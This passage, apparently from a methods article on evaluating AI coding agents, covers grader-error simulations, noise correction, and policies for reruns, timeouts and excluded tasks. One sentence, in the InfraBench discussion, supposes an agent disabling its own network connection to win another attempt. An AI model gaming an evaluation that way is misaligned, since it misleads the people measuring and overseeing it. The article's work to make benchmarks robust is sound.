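Another approach is to leave the scores uncorrected and simulate how much grading errors could change the result. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine models on 100 investment-banking tasks. An AI grader marks each task against an average of about 150 pass-or-fail criteria. The grader agreed with human decisions on 88.2% of 1,356 criteria, and it passed 18.6% of the criteria that humans had marked as failed.

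The researchers ran 500 simulations in which they randomly changed the grader's decisions, using error rates estimated for each category of criterion. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 came first and second every time, and only the models in third to fifth place ever changed rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which originally scored 53.6% and 53.2%, swapped places in 6.8% of simulations.

The simulation is good evidence that random grading errors don't determine the ranking, but it treats every error as independent. With about 15,000 criteria per model, independent errors mostly cancel out and move a score by only tenths of a point. Errors that recur across many criteria, or a tendency to favour one model's style, would not cancel out. Flipping harness verdicts independently would leave out the same kinds of error, such as a missing package that fails one model on ten tasks. A more demanding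 simulation would change verdicts for whole tasks at once or use different error rates for different models.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) examines whether to correct for noise, mainly in the correlation between two noisy measurements. Noise pulls a correlation toward zero. The textbook correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities, which the researcher estimates from repeated measurements. For two scores of how hard images are to classify, this gave impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, in 70 of 100 image classes. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, so dividing by them produced enormous numbers. Using separate data for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate in the denominator can still be near zero.

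Their rule is to correct only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and otherwise to report the uncorrected value and say so. The correction divides by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities, so it is more likely to be too small than too large. In simulations with 50 items and low reliability, the rule left the value uncorrected 87% of the time and did about as well as never correcting. With 500 items, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule does not protect against errors that recur in every repeat, because the reliabilities are estimated from the repeats.

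Li and Ni prove their guarantees only for correlations, but the correction for a judge's agreement score also divides by an uncertain estimate, 1 − *s*. That correction produced an impossible accuracy of 101.5% when *f* was off by one point. A comparable rule would be to correct the judge's score only if a checked sample of pairs shows that *s* is clearly above zero, and then to use the low end of the interval for *s*. For the judge with 80% agreement and *s* between 20% and 35%, this gives an accuracy of 87.5%, which the evaluator can report beside the uncorrected 80%.

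## Should a failed run be repeated, excluded or counted as a failure?

Correcting scores afterwards requires error rates that are hard to estimate, so evaluators also try to prevent wrong verdicts during the runs. When a run crashes or times out, they can count it as a failure, repeat it or exclude it, but each policy introduces its own bias.

Counting every failed run as a failure is the simplest policy, but it leaves all the false failures in the results. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biology data analysis, counts crashed and missing runs as failures and describes this as conservative. That is fair for a single model's score, because crashes can only lower it, but not for a comparison between models. If the sandbox makes Model A crash more often than Model B, the policy inflates B's score relative to A's.

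### Repeating the tests on the same code

Suppose that in any single run the harness fails 2% of correct responses and passes 1% of incorrect ones, and that errors in different runs are independent. One common policy is to rerun only the failures, up to twice, and accept any pass. A correct response then fails only if all three runs go wrong, so *f* drops to 0.02³, or 0.0008%. But an incorrect response gets three chances to pass by mistake, so *g* rises to 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. Taking the majority verdict of three runs lowers both rates:

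| Policy | False-fail rate (*f*) | False-pass rate (*g*) | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 responses if 95% are correct | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 responses if 10% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 1% | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| Any pass in up to three runs | 0.0008% | 2.97% | 1.5 | 26.7 |
| Majority of three runs | 0.12% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

When nearly all the code is correct, accepting code that passes any of its runs works almost as well as requiring it to pass a majority, because there is little incorrect code to accept by mistake. On very hard tasks, accepting any pass produces more than twice as many wrong verdicts as requiring a majority.

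Deciding by majority takes more runs than accepting any pass because the evaluator has to rerun passes as well as failures. A third run is needed only when the first two disagree, so if 95% of responses are correct, a majority takes about 2.04 runs per response, compared with 1.12.

Repeats help less if the errors are concentrated in a few responses. In an earlier example, 4% of correct responses failed half their runs and the rest never failed. Taking the majority of three runs would still fail half of that 4%, leaving *f* at 2%, while accepting a response if any of the three runs passed would cut *f* to 0.5%. Neither policy helps with stable errors. A network fault that lasts ten minutes can spoil three runs in a row, so it is better to spread repeats over time or across machines.

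Patches sometimes pass after repeated failures. Ding and colleagues reran a Python patch that the official SWE-bench Pro evaluation had rejected. It passed one run and failed all the others, although the set-ups were identical, and they did not establish why. If any pass were enough, the patch would have counted as solved.

Software companies accept this risk to avoid delaying development. The build system for Google's Chromium browser reruns a failing test up to five times and ignores the failure if any rerun passes. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that timed out after 31 seconds and then passed in 15 when rerun. Developers traced the failure to a real cause, a huge memory request that occasionally crashed the graphics process.

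Dropping flaky tests is riskier. Across 10,000 Chromium builds, Haben and colleagues found that tests with a history of flakiness caught more than a third of the bugs that new changes introduced. An evaluator who removed every such test from a coding benchmark could lose many true failures along with the false ones.

The evaluator should choose a policy before seeing the results. In their follow-up study, Ding and colleagues required the reference solution to pass every run in the ordinary set-up, so a single intermittent crash made the whole study inconclusive. They suggest running each reference solution a fixed number of times beforehand and excluding tasks on which it is unstable. The results would then apply only to the more stable tasks.

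### Repeating the model's attempt

If an agent crashes halfway through a task, there is no finished patch to test again. Repeating the run gives the model another attempt, which may produce different code.

Suppose a model solves a task on 60% of attempts, writes wrong code on 20%, and on the other 20% writes code that runs out of memory because its approach is wasteful. If crashes count as failures, the model's score is 60%. If the evaluator excludes crashed attempts, or restarts each one until it finishes, the model's expected score is 60 / 80, or 75%.

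The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, warns about this bias and recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the others. The institute's *Scoring Policy* adds that a retry can rerun the model even when only the scoring failed.

Saving the agent's work avoids some of these extra attempts. If grading breaks down after an agent has finished, *SWE-Residual* (2026) reruns the tests on the saved files where possible. It restarts the agent after a network, model-service or container failure, but counts the run as a failure if the agent uses up its budget.

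It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a crash. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer systems, uses the timing of the failure to decide. A run that fails before the agent starts work is repeated without penalty, and any later failure counts against the agent. This prevents an agent from getting another attempt by disabling its own network connection, but a hardware fault during the attempt may also count against the agent.

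Developers disagree most about timeouts. *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns attempts that hit a hard time limit but not wrong answers, which gives a slow agent more chances than one that quickly answers wrong. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures but counts agents' timeouts as failures.

An agent that times out may still have solved the task. Terminal-Bench runs its tests on whatever the agent left behind, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of graded timeouts passed. Evaluators should therefore grade the work before deciding how to treat the timeout.

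The right policy also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining errors as failures, because it was also testing the hosts' reliability. For its ordinary benchmark scores, it nearly always resolves such errors before publishing.

### Excluding failed runs

Excluding a failed run is safe only if the failure had nothing to do with the code, as with a power cut. Timeouts are often related to the code.

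Excluding timeouts can give an unfair lead to a model that writes slow code. Suppose two models each solve 800 of 1,000 tasks. Model A gives wrong answers on the other 200, while Model B gives 100 wrong answers and writes 100 programs that are too slow for the task. Both score 80% if timeouts count as failures. If the evaluator excludes timeouts, Model B scores 800 / 900, or 88.9%, and leads by about nine points. Dropping those 100 tasks for both models doesn't remove this lead, because Model A would still score about 80% if it does equally well on the dropped and remaining tasks.

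SkillsBench shows how much this choice can change published data. It compares coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. One of its two public data exports had already dropped the timeouts. The other kept them, but 1,029 had no score. In an audit of the benchmark, Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, counted these as failures, partly because 385 of 387 comparable timeouts with scores had scored zero. They then repeated the analysis without them:

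| | Unscored timeouts counted as failures | Unscored timeouts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without skills, second export | 26.4% | 31.7% |
| Timeout rate with skills, second export | 23.6% | 9.0% |
| Timeout rate without skills, second export | 24.1% | 7.1% |
| Agent-and-task combinations that did worse with skills, both exports | 206 | 169 |

Skills appeared to raise the timeout rate by about a quarter when unscored timeouts were excluded, but made almost no difference to it when all timeouts were included. The choice also changed the measured benefit of skills by more than five percentage points on 20 of the 83 tasks, although Zhang and Long's main conclusions held either way.

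Excluding failed runs is easier to defend when the aim is to score a judge. In the earlier example with 95% correct code, 35 of the 128 discordant pairs were spurious. If timeouts produced all 35 of those and 20 of the 93 real pairs, dropping every timeout would leave 73 real pairs and no spurious ones. The score would better measure how well the judge spots wrong answers, but would no longer show whether it recognises code that is too slow.

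Excluding a few runs matters little if the evaluator reports how many. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports *coverage*, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 runs had scores. The 11 unscored runs could change an overall pass rate by at most about half a percentage point.

Averaging repeated runs can hide exclusions. If Inspect runs a sample twice and can score only one of the results, which is correct, by default it records the sample as fully correct and reports no unscored samples.

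### Tasks that could not run

Sometimes the evaluator has to exclude a whole task. OpenAI (2025) reported results for o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 23 did not run on its infrastructure. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how hard test environments are to build and maintain.

OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for every model in that announcement, so no model could gain an advantage by crashing on a hard task. Comparing those scores with results on all 500 tasks is less reliable. OpenAI reported 54.6% for GPT-4.1 on the 477 tasks and noted that the score would be 52.1% if the missing 23 counted as failures. If the model had solved all 23, it would have scored 56.7%. This 4.6-point range is wider than the gap between many leaderboard entries.

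Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that its evaluations leave out 16 tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The true effect is probably smaller. At least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16, and excluding them would have changed GPT-5 mini's leaderboard score by only 0.1 points. Other developers have used different subsets. GPT-5's score covered 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covered 489, while later Anthropic models were run on all 500. If verdicts for each task were published, readers could compare two models on only the tasks both attempted.

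### Setting limits that cause fewer failures

Better resource limits reduce the number of failed runs that evaluators have to decide how to handle. Anthropic recommends that the sandbox guarantee each task a set amount of memory and kill the container only at a higher limit, which leaves room for brief spikes in memory use. For a task specified at 2 GB, the sandbox might guarantee 2 GB and kill the container at 6 GB.

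The evaluator chooses the higher limit by running the benchmark at both levels and checking that the scores do not differ measurably. In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, a limit of three times the specification met this condition. The right multiple depends on the benchmark, so Anthropic advises evaluators to report it.

This check can make an overly generous limit look acceptable, because a small experiment will rarely find a significant difference. The two-point difference in Anthropic's experiment, for example, would matter in a close contest. A stricter version would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and use enough runs to rule out anything bigger.

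Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method for version 4.0 and now gives agents eight hours for every task. The strongest models rarely or never reach that limit, so the scores contain less noise from timeouts but are also a weaker measure of speed. Its version numbers show whether a change requires rerunning the agents, as new resource limits do, or only regrading their work, as corrected tests do.

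Shared limits work only if everyone follows them. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) asked the developers of the agent OB-1 to resubmit their results with the correct time limits. After they did, it restored OB-1 to the leaderboard, again in first place. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the current instructions for Terminal-Bench 2.1, requires at least five attempts per task and bars custom time or resource limits. It also lets developers add reruns of failed tasks. Reruns are harmless after an infrastructure fault, but if an agent has given five wrong answers to a task, further attempts can only raise its average.

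### What a pairwise report should state

Readers can judge how much these choices affected a comparison if the report gives:

- the limits on time, memory and network access, and how the sandbox enforces them, including whether the time limit covers processor time or wall-clock time;
- the number of wrong answers, timeouts, memory failures, other crashes and harness errors for each model;
- which failures the evaluator repeated and how many times, whether the model wrote new code, and how the evaluator combined the verdicts;
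- how many pairs the evaluator dropped and why, with the range of results possible if those pairs had counted for either model;
- how many reference solutions passed and how many empty answers failed in the same harness.
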